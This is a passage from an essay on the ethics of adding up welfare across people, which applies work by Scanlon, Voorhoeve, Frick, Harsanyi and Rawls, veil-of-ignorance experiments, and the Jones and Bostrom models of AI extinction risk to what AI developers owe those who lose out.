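This is a powerful argument, but it doesn't establish how many headaches would outweigh a life. If the chain has twelve steps and each needs ten times as many people as the one before, it ends with a trillion people with headaches, far more than have ever lived. Someone could accept Norcross's conclusion and still think that 1.2 billion minutes are too few to outweigh a life.

Norcross also pointed to speed limits. Lower limits would save lives, yet most people accept higher ones because they make journeys quicker. His critics can reply that every driver gets the quicker journeys and has only a small chance of dying, so what each person can expect from the higher limit may justify it. Jones has no such prospect, since he is the one getting the shocks.

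A complete ban on adding up different people's claims also has strange results. In one of Parfit's later cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all live to 30 without help. We can enable either Blue to live to 70 or everyone to live to 35. If people may object only on their own behalf, Blue has the strongest objection, because she could miss out on 35 years and each of the others on only five. The ban therefore favours giving Blue 40 more years, although the alternative would add about five million years of life in total. The ban doesn't protect anyone from a loss in this case, since neither option would shorten anyone's life.

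### Scanlon changes his mind

Scanlon now agrees that the ban was a mistake. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), a paper he presented at New York University, he argues that anyone deciding whether to object to a principle must consider everybody's reasons, and that he was wrong to consider only the strongest reason on the other side.

Suppose a rescuer can save either three people on one rock or four on another. Wendy, one of the four, objects to a principle that would let the rescuer save the three. If the rescuer acts on her objection, those three people die, but the three others on her own rock live. These reasons balance, so nothing outweighs Wendy's own reason to live, and she can reasonably reject the principle. The others on her rock offset the harm to the three, but they do not make her death any worse for her. Each of the four could make the same argument, so if the rescuer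 saves the three, each of the four has a personal complaint.

This is an ingenious way to let numbers count without treating a group as if it could suffer. It works neatly only when everyone has the same amount at stake. When the harms are unequal, Scanlon would need to know, for example, how many cases of paraplegia balance one death. He says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this, contractualist or otherwise.

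He also offers a new explanation of the transmitter room, in which reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. Their relevance depends on the relationship between the people involved as well as on how much is at stake. Even if the station promised viewers an uninterrupted match, and some of them paid for it, that promise doesn't oblige the station to leave a man in agony, so the viewers have no claims to add up. When the station schedules routine maintenance, their wishes do count, and so does the number of viewers.

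For the one-minute update, this means a company should take the 1.2 billion lost minutes seriously when deciding when to take its service offline, but ignore them when the alternative is somebody's death. That fits what most people think. But Scanlon admits that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question", and that relying on it makes his theory less able to explain why acts are wrong. A utilitarian could fairly object that he has assumed the point in dispute, which is whether many small gains can outweigh one terrible loss.

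### Counting only the claims that come close

Alex Voorhoeve offered a more definite rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Each person has a claim, which is stronger the more she stands to gain or lose and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We add up the relevant claims and choose the option with the largest sum. Philosophers call views of this kind limited aggregation, because they allow claims to be added up in some cases but not others.

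Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by considering what people may save for themselves instead of helping a stranger. If a woman may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, a lost arm is close enough to a death to count against it, and enough lost arms can outweigh a death. She may not save her umbrella rather than the stranger, so no number of lost umbrellas can outweigh a death, and presumably no number of lost minutes can either.

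The rule fits many people's judgements about two groups, but its results can be unstable with three. Suppose a rescue team has time to help only one of the groups below, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| What will happen without help | People | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Loss of a leg | 3 | 40 | 120 |
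| A broken wrist | 20 | 12 | 240 |

If the team must choose between preventing the death and saving the legs, it should save the legs, because those claims are relevant and have the larger sum. Between the legs and the wrists, it should save the wrists. But between the wrists and preventing the death, it should prevent the death, because a claim of 12 is too weak to count against one of 100. So the three rankings again form a circle.

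When the team can reach all three groups, the risk of death makes the wrists irrelevant, and the team should save the legs. Now suppose a landslide blocks the road to the dying person. The strongest remaining claim is the loss of legs, at only 40, which makes the wrists relevant, so the team should help the twenty people instead of the three. The three people then lose their legs because of the landslide, even though the team was not going to use that road.

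Voorhoeve accepts that which claims count can depend on what else is at stake. John Halstead's reply, *The Numbers Always Count* (2016), argues for adding up all claims, however small. A developer has special reason to worry about answers that change with the available options, because it chooses among many possible releases and can easily add or remove some.

Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) raises a different problem. For example, a pill might cure a migraine but have a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the person who takes it. The pill seems well worth taking for any one patient. If a billion patients take it, we should expect about one death and a billion fewer migraines. Someone who thinks that no number of migraines can outweigh a death has to explain why it is right to give the pill to any one patient but wrong to give it to all billion.

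Contractualists are still trying to solve this problem. Van Gils's *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* offers them a choice between Sequential Claims-Matching, a version of the relevance rule, and a "mixed solution" that doesn't limit aggregation at all. The intuition about Jones is strong enough to justify the search, but nobody has yet turned it into a rule that a company could apply to a long list of options without some surprising results.

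### What a developer owes the people who lose

The objection is more about justification than benefit. Ikeda reads Rawls as making a point about what people can demand of one another. On this reading, Rawls's complaint is that utilitarians fail to give each person a justification that makes sense from her own point of view, not that they will choose unfair policies. Scanlon would answer someone who complains by saying that the justification for the decision gives her objections as much consideration as anyone else's.

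A company could sometimes say this truthfully to the translator. Suppose the same technology detects a man's cancer early enough to save his life. He has more at stake than she does, so the company can justify her loss without adding up anyone's gains. She may accept the justification, but she is still worse off. If the company promised that she would benefit, it has broken that promise, even though it did nothing wrong in releasing the technology.

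The objection also does not apply to someone whom the technology leaves no better or worse off. She has suffered no loss that anyone must justify, yet on the each-person reading the company has failed her too. Rawls, Nozick and Scanlon give reasons not to impose certain losses on people, but those reasons do not establish a duty to make every person on Earth better off. There may not even be a set of principles that everyone could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nagel's worry that, in such an unequal world, any principle about helping the poor will either require too much of the rich, from their point of view, or do too little for the destitute, from theirs.

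The translator can still ask for more than an explanation. Suppose the company could pay for her to train for other work by charging each user a few cents. Her objection to losing her living is much stronger than any one user's objection to paying, and on Scanlon's original view the users can't add their objections together to outweigh hers. Even if the benefit to the man with cancer justifies releasing the technology, it doesn't justify denying her help that would cost each user so little.

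## A gain in expectation for each person

Taurek thought a Coast Guard captain could justify a rescue policy to every islander, as long as none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. Similarly, a technology that will leave some people worse off may still improve everyone's prospects if nobody can tell beforehand who those people will be. Its developers could then claim to have done something good for each person while also raising total welfare, which offers a way to reconcile the two readings of their pledge.

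A judgement is *ex ante* if it rests on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and *ex post* if it rests on what happened to them. A person's expected gain is the average of her possible gains and losses, weighted by probability. Someone with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 4 has an expected gain of 3, although she will never gain exactly 3.

### An equal chance of being anyone

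Two years before he published his theorem about sums, Harsanyi (1953) argued for judging a society by its average welfare in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, write that he sketched the argument in a few lines. The economist William Vickrey had made a similar argument in 1945.

People tend to favour arrangements that suit their own position. To remove this bias, we imagine an observer who knows what every position in a society is like but not which one she will occupy, and who has an equal chance of occupying each. If the society has n people with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, her expected utility is their average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. If she is consistent about risk, she will choose the society where this average is highest.

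If we treat the welfare levels in the example of the hundred people as utilities, she would choose the bold release, which gives her an expected 57, over the cautious one, which gives her 55 for certain.

But the hundred real people already know who they are. Even if everyone could name the ten who will lose, Harsanyi's observer would still choose the bold release, because she would still have an equal chance of being any of the hundred. His argument therefore supports the aggregate reading but doesn't reconcile it with the each-person reading. He later suggested that a sort of lottery before birth had already given every child an equal chance of being anybody, but that doesn't help a translator who is about to lose her clients. The developer can tell her that she gained in expectation only if her own prospects improve.

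### When someone can name the losers

If each of the hundred people has a one in ten chance of losing, each has an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. This equals the average gain because everybody faces the same chances. If the ten losers are known beforehand, each of them expects to lose 20 and each of the other ninety expects to gain 10.

People will often know something in between. For example, they may know that all ten losers work in a particular trade, but not which members of the trade will lose.

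| Size of the group known to include all ten losers | Each member's chance of losing | Each member's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7 |
| 40 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 33% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | −5 |
| 10 | 100% | −20 |

Anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of losing has worse prospects with the technology than without it. So the developer needs the risk to be spread fairly widely, though it doesn't need to be completely ignorant of who will lose.

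This gives the developer a bad incentive to avoid finding out who will lose. Suppose it releases the technology believing that everyone faces the same risk, when a week of research would have shown that the ten losers are all translators. The research would not have changed what happened to anyone, but the developer could no longer have said that everyone gained in expectation, because it would have known that the translators could expect to lose.

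Whether each person gains in expectation also depends on how we identify people. Suppose everybody knows that ten translators will lose, and we give each of the hundred people a sealed envelope containing a different random number from 1 to 100. The holder of any given number has a one in ten chance of being a translator, and so has an expected gain of 7. All hundred people therefore have good prospects when we identify them by number, even though each translator can be sure of losing 20.

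*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that "each person's prospects" is not fully defined. If a developer may use whichever descriptions of people suit it, the rule of improving everyone's prospects becomes a version of utilitarianism. The paper argues for a stricter reading, under which prospects must be no worse however we describe people. But if "the first person to lose" is an acceptable description, the bold release fails this test even when nobody can name the losers, because the first person to lose will certainly lose 20. A developer would need a principled reason to allow names and jobs but exclude descriptions like that one.

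### One person at a time

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that we may do whatever is best in expectation for each person. If I am acting for Ann alone, he reasons, it is fine to do what gives her the best prospects, even though it might turn out badly. Dealing with a group may consist of dealing with many individuals, so it is hard to see why it would be wrong to do for all of them what is fine for each.

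Suppose the developer has a hundred switches, one for each person. Pressing a switch gives its owner a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, and affects nobody else. Pressing Ann's switch for her sake seems fine, and so does pressing each of the others for its owner's sake. Pressing all hundred is the same as releasing the technology to everyone. Anyone who objects to the release therefore has to explain what is wrong with doing a hundred things that each seem fine.

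This argument is strong for something like a drug, where each patient's risk comes from her own dose. It works less well for a technology that changes what other people do. The translator lost her clients because the company gave them a chatbot, and she would have lost them even if her own switch had stayed off. If switches affect people other than their owners, pressing Ben's for his sake may be bad for Ann, and the release is no longer a set of separate favours to a hundred people.

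### The long run

The British economist John Hicks suggested in 1941 judging policies as a long series rather than one at a time. Each policy that makes the economy more efficient may hurt somebody, but he thought that if a society keeps choosing such policies, almost everyone will probably end up better off.

We can test this by splitting the bold release into ten smaller ones. Each raises the welfare of ninety of the hundred people by 1 and lowers that of the other ten by 2. Someone who loses from k of the ten releases loses 2k in total and gains 10 − k from the others, so her welfare changes by 10 − 3k. She ends up better off if she loses from three or fewer, and worse off otherwise.

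If the losers in each round are chosen at random, regardless of who lost before, a person's chance of losing in at least four of ten rounds is about 1.3 per cent. The table gives the results for other numbers of rounds.

| Independent rounds | Share of people behind | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 800 million |
| 5 | 8.1% | 650 million |
| 10 | 1.3% | 100 million |
| 20 | 0.24% | 19 million |

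John Hicks's "almost everyone" fairly describes this result. Most of those who are behind after ten rounds are behind by only 2, whereas the original bold release left each loser behind by 20. But 100 million people, more than the population of Germany, are still behind, and a developer that had promised to benefit each person would have broken that promise to all of them.

The result depends on the rounds being independent. If the same ten people lose every time, then after ten rounds ten per cent are behind by 20 each, the same outcome as the single bold release. Each further round adds to their losses.

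A case in between can leave even more people behind. Suppose ten losers are picked at random each round from the same twenty people. Each of the twenty then has an even chance of losing in any round, and an 83 per cent chance of losing at least four rounds out of ten. About 17 of the hundred end up behind, compared with ten when the same people always lose, because the losses reach more people and most of them still lose often enough to fall behind.

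John Hicks's claim therefore requires evidence about whether the same groups lose repeatedly. It also holds only if people live long enough for later gains to make up for their losses. A translator who loses her clients at sixty has fewer chances to catch up than one who loses them at twenty-five, and nobody could catch up if a technology killed everyone.

### Whether good prospects are enough

Even if nobody can predict who will lose, and everyone's prospects improve, philosophers disagree about whether that gives the people who end up losing an adequate justification for the release.

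The philosopher Johann Frick defends a view called ex ante contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Like Scanlon, he asks what each person could object to on her own behalf, but he measures the objection by her prospects at the time of the decision. In an example close to one of his, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another will fully protect 999 children in every thousand and do nothing for the other one. A parent thinking only of her own child might well choose the second vaccine, although about a thousand children will die. Since it offers each child the better prospect, we can defend it without adding up benefits to different children. The paper's subtitle describes this as a way to "count the numbers without aggregating".

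If we judged only by outcomes, a child who died would have a far stronger complaint than any child with a limp, and on Scanlon's original view that would be enough to rule out the second vaccine. This would bring back the problem of the veto, since almost any useful activity occasionally kills somebody.

But suppose doctors know beforehand which thousand children have a gene that makes the second vaccine useless. Those children now have no chance of surviving with it, so Frick's view favours the first vaccine. The number of deaths is the same as before, and only the doctors' knowledge has changed. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that such views give moral weight to information about people's identities that should be irrelevant. He also thinks views based on outcomes give the wrong answers when an activity imposes small risks on many people. His proposal counts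 both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have had to live with.

Public health officials face a similar choice between lowering everyone's risk a little and helping the few people in most danger. The first may save more lives. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

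The prospects view also changes the verdict on the software update that saved each user a minute but shortened one woman's life by forty years. If all 1.2 billion users had an equal chance of being that woman, each gave up about one second of expected life to save a minute. People make similar trades whenever they hurry across a busy road, and she might have accepted the risk herself beforehand.

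The gain is about 57 times the loss, as it was when we added up everyone's time. When everyone faces the same risk, each person's expected gain equals the average gain, so a release is an improvement on the prospects view exactly when it is one on the aggregate reading. Frick gives a different reason for accepting the update, but that reason does no more to protect whoever dies.

### Deciding as if we knew

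In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that better prospects for everyone can be a bad reason for a choice. They cite a US task force that in 2009 recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties, because it judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But routine screening would have prevented some early deaths, so the recommendation left the women who ended up worst off considerably worse off.

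To isolate the problem, they imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She can give both boys a safe medicine or give both a risky one. The safe medicine leaves each boy with a considerable impairment. The risky one gives one boy perfect sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, and each boy is equally likely to get perfect sight. They assign perfect sight a utility of 1.

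| Medicine and result | Adam | Bill | Expected utility for each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky, if Adam is lucky | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky, if Bill is lucky | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives both boys better prospects. But Teresa cares especially about the worse off. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine for the other boy's sake. She would do so whichever boy it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it is irrational not to choose the safe medicine now.

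Teresa might reply that a guardian looking after only Bill would have picked the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardian would have picked it only because he didn't know the result. An ideal guardian would know, and the ideal guardian of one of the two boys would object. They add that if Teresa could have found out the result without giving anything up and didn't, she couldn't defend herself to Bill by pointing to everyone's ignorance. The same goes for the developer that avoids finding out that translators will lose.

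The choice between the bold and cautious releases has the same structure. The bold release offers each of the hundred people an expected gain of 7, and the cautious one offers each a certain gain of 5. But someone who gives moderate priority to the worse off, with e set to 2 in the weighted sum, prefers the cautious release no matter which ten people would lose from the bold one. A developer that shares that priority and knows that exactly ten people would lose from the bold release should choose the cautious one, even though the bold one offers everyone a larger expected gain.

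Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that the argument doesn't apply when only one person's welfare is at stake, or when everyone will win or lose together. Suppose a third release has a 90 per cent chance of raising the welfare of all hundred people by 10 and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it by 20. Each person's prospects are the same as with the bold release. But with full information, the developer would sometimes choose this release and sometimes the cautious one, depending on whether everyone would gain or lose, so it can't infer now what it would decide.

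The argument also does not strictly apply when the number of losers is uncertain. If each of the hundred people faces an independent one in ten risk, perhaps only five will lose, in which case even someone with e set to 2 would prefer the bold release. This exception hardly matters for eight billion people, because the share who lose would almost certainly be very close to one in ten.

A utilitarian can reject the argument at the start. The risky medicine produces a total utility of 1.65 and the safe one 1.6, so someone who adds up utilities would choose the risky one even with full information. *The Equality Objection* uses the same case to criticize rival theories, because they can reject a gamble that everyone would rationally prefer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their view has this consequence but think the preference should not count, since it comes from not knowing who will lose.

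Hare would ask them how it could be wrong for Teresa to give the risky medicine to both boys, one at a time, when they allow her to give it to a boy whose interests are the only ones at stake. They could answer that once Adam has taken it, Bill's interests are no longer the only ones she should consider. If she gives it to Bill as well, one boy will certainly end up with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment. But that answer will convince only someone who already thinks that the gap between the boys matters, or that the worse-off boy's interests deserve extra weight.

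Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that the view behind Peter Diamond's hospital example may be right, and that an equal chance may make an unequal result less unfair. If so, the unlucky boy's fair chance might make the risky medicine the better choice. But they insist that a chance that comes to nothing neither compensates him for his loss nor satisfies any of his interests in well-being.

That is a serious problem for treating a gain in expectation as a benefit to each person. The company can honestly tell the translator that the release was a good bet for her, if it was, but not that it made her life better. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* identifies a related problem for ex ante contractualism. If good prospects fully justified a risky practice to everyone, it would be hard to explain why we owe anything to the people it later harms, yet most of us think we do.

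### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls used a thought experiment like Harsanyi's to reach a different conclusion. He imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have. As Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Rawls expected people to give priority to the worst off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return. Researchers have since asked real people to make this kind of choice.

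The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran some of the best-known experiments, starting in the 1980s. They typically put students in groups of five and gave them four rules for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximize the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Each group discussed the rules and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then assigned each student an income at random and paid them accordingly.

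Roughly four groups in five chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Far fewer chose the highest average alone, and hardly any chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, so neither prediction was very accurate. In the hundred-person example, a group following the most popular rule would choose the cautious release if the minimum were 40, because the bold one leaves ten people at 30. If the minimum were 25, the group would choose the bold release.

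Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101, leaving out those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some much denser than others, and earned a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

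Participants chose between two rules for the assistant. One was to help the most disadvantaged players, and the other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had dense fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged |
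|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times higher |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

Odds compare how many people choose an option with how many don't. If half the people who knew their position chose to help the disadvantaged, odds 2.6 times higher behind the veil would mean that 72 per cent chose to help. The figure for the first study is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

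In *How can we build human values into AI?*, a post for general readers, Gabriel and McKee (2023) report that the pattern appeared in all five studies. The paper doesn't support this for the fifth study, where participants saw charts of the results but no description of the rules. This matters because the phrase "most disadvantaged" may itself encourage people to think about fairness.

After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged behind the veil kept their choice even though it would now cost them money, compared with 29 per cent of those who had chosen the rule that produced the most trees. So most people who chose to help the worst off were not just insuring themselves against a bad field, since they kept the rule once they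 had a good one.

The participants' explanations fit this. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil on the researchers' measure, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been trying to make their choice sound better. But in an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, which caution alone wouldn't explain.

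Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that the veil can also lead people to favour saving the greatest number. In one case, a hospital could take oxygen from one patient to save nine others, and people who first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten were more likely to approve. This needn't conflict with the results about trees. In the hospital case, someone dies either way. All ten patients stand to lose their lives, so the choice that gives each the best chance of surviving also saves the most people.

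None of this shows that people would accept the bold release. The assistant in the harvesting game only adds trees, so it leaves nobody worse off. Participants were deciding who should gain, not whether some should lose so that others could gain more. They could also choose between only two rules, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a mixed rule, the kind most of Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

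Overall, the experiments on sharing income and trees count against the idea that people behind a veil want the highest average. But Harsanyi's argument is about average utility, and the experiments measured money or trees. Suppose one society pays half its members $10,000 and the other half $90,000, and another pays half $40,000 and half $50,000. The first has the higher average income, $50,000 compared with $45,000, but if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the second has the higher average welfare. Someone who chose the second society might therefore be choosing the highest average utility, as Harsanyi predicted.

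That explanation doesn't work for the harvesting game, where no one could earn more than £1.50 from the harvest. A few more pence are worth about as much to someone with a full field as to someone with a sparse one, so a participant who wanted the highest average welfare should have asked for as many trees as possible. Most participants behind the veil instead asked the assistant to help the players with the fewest trees.

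## What two models of AI recommend when welfare is added up

Researchers have also added up welfare for a far bigger gamble than the harvesting game, where the worst outcome for a player was a small bonus. Advanced AI may make everyone's life much better, or it may kill everyone. The economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs it against longer lives. Anyone who wants to maximize total welfare has to make this kind of calculation, and the answer depends heavily on assumptions that aren't stated in a pledge to benefit humanity.

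### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who controls an advanced AI and wants to maximise total welfare. For each year that the planner runs the AI, everyone's consumption grows by 10 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past century and a half. Each year also brings a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Jones says that he made up the figures for risk. (The numbers here come from his working paper. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), followed a year later.)

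If the planner runs the AI for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. With N people who each get welfare u(c) from consuming c, the planner chooses T to make

e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible.

The planner also needs to know how much being alive is worth compared with consuming more. A typical estimate for the United States values a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year adds 10 per cent to consumption but brings a 1 per cent chance of losing life worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6 per cent. The gain is larger, so the planner should start. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative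 to further consumption, and the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent from the beginning, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

How long it takes to reach the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

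with the logarithm of c replacing the second term when γ is 1. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū sets how good it is to be alive. The formula has the same shape as the weighted sum for helping the worse off, but here it converts consumption into welfare. The number γ, called the curvature, takes the place of e, and the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the planner runs the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Chance of extinction |
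|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone. On the scale that Jones uses, yearly welfare today is 6, and multiplying consumption by 55 raises it to 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 gives an expected welfare of about 6.7, which is more than 6. If γ is 2, yearly welfare can never go above 7, however rich people become. The same gamble then gives an expected welfare of about 4.7, which is less than 6, so the planner should refuse it.

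Assuming a logarithm matters much more here than it seemed to when the question was who should get a gift of $1,000. A developer that promised to maximise total welfare would have to choose a value of γ before it could tell whether a 30 per cent risk of extinction was a good bet or a terrible one.

### When AI also makes people live longer

Jones also considers a single decision whether to adopt AI, which carries a one-off risk that everybody dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI might also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept in each case.

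| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. At those values, the prospect of infinite consumption hardly changes how much risk the planner would accept, because people soon have nearly all the welfare that consumption can give them.

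Halving the death rate greatly raises the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, the planner would accept a risk of about 26 per cent for the lower death rate alone, even if growth stayed at 2 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

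Giving more weight to the future can push the answer either way. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent if death rates stay the same, because more is at stake, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. Jones makes the same point with a simpler case, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount the future at all. Doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, so the planner would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Everyone alive today would face that risk, though many of the people who would enjoy the longer lives haven't been born yet.

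Adding up welfare can also support caution. Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to argue for much more spending on safety. The value usually placed on a life in the United States implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI would be worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations were ignored.

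### Where the losers went

Everyone in the first model is identical. Jones multiplies one person's welfare by the number of people, N, which then drops out of the calculation because everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk. Whatever maximises total welfare therefore also gives each person the best prospects. The model includes no one like a translator who loses her clients while everyone else gets richer, and the only way to lose is to die along with everybody else.

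Jones's assumptions rule out any conflict between raising total welfare and keeping a promise to each person, so his model can't be used to test whether the two are compatible. He does say that if people differed, those with low consumption would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption would do more for them, and rich or cautious people would be less willing.

His formula can show how large the disagreement would be. Suppose γ is 2, the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, which is best for someone who consumes $40,000. A second person consumes half as much, a third consumes twice as much, and everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

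| Consumption today | Yearly welfare without AI | Expected yearly welfare with it |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.00 | 5.47 |
| $40,000 | 6.00 | 6.08 |
| $80,000 | 6.50 | 6.39 |
| Total | 17.50 | 17.94 |

The total rises, but the richest of the three would be better off in expectation without the AI. Few people will worry much about someone on $80,000, but a poor person who gained nothing from the growth would also be worse off in expectation, because she would face the same risk of death as everyone else.

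### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with years of life instead of consumption. He considers only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either.

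His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he takes the average person to have about 40 years left. He supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year. If that rate never rose, they would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

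Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. The average person can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with the launch and 40 without it. The launch gives her more years if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller success that adds only 20 years. The average person would then have 60 years left instead of 40, so x must be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Jones's one in three matches this only by coincidence, since he got his figure from growth in consumption and didn't assume that anyone would live longer.

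Bostrom then extends the simple model by discounting later years by 3 per cent a year, assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and allowing for diminishing returns, so that ten extra years matter less to someone who already has a thousand. Applying his figures to the same choice between launching now and never launching shows how much each assumption matters.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Highest risk at which launching is better than never launching |
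|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | 97% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 44% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Extra life has diminishing returns | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. So the famous 97 per cent depends on valuing a year in the distant future as highly as next year. (Bostrom's measure of diminishing returns is 0.26, far below the 2 or 3 that makes Jones's planner cautious. The two can't be compared directly, because his applies to years of life and Jones's applies to consumption.)

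### How long to wait

A developer doesn't have to choose between now and never. If safety research lowers the risk each year, it can wait, though people will go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model of this choice, without discounting or the other refinements, the best time to wait is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. Here are the results for a risk that starts at 50 per cent.

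| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Share of people who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 9% |

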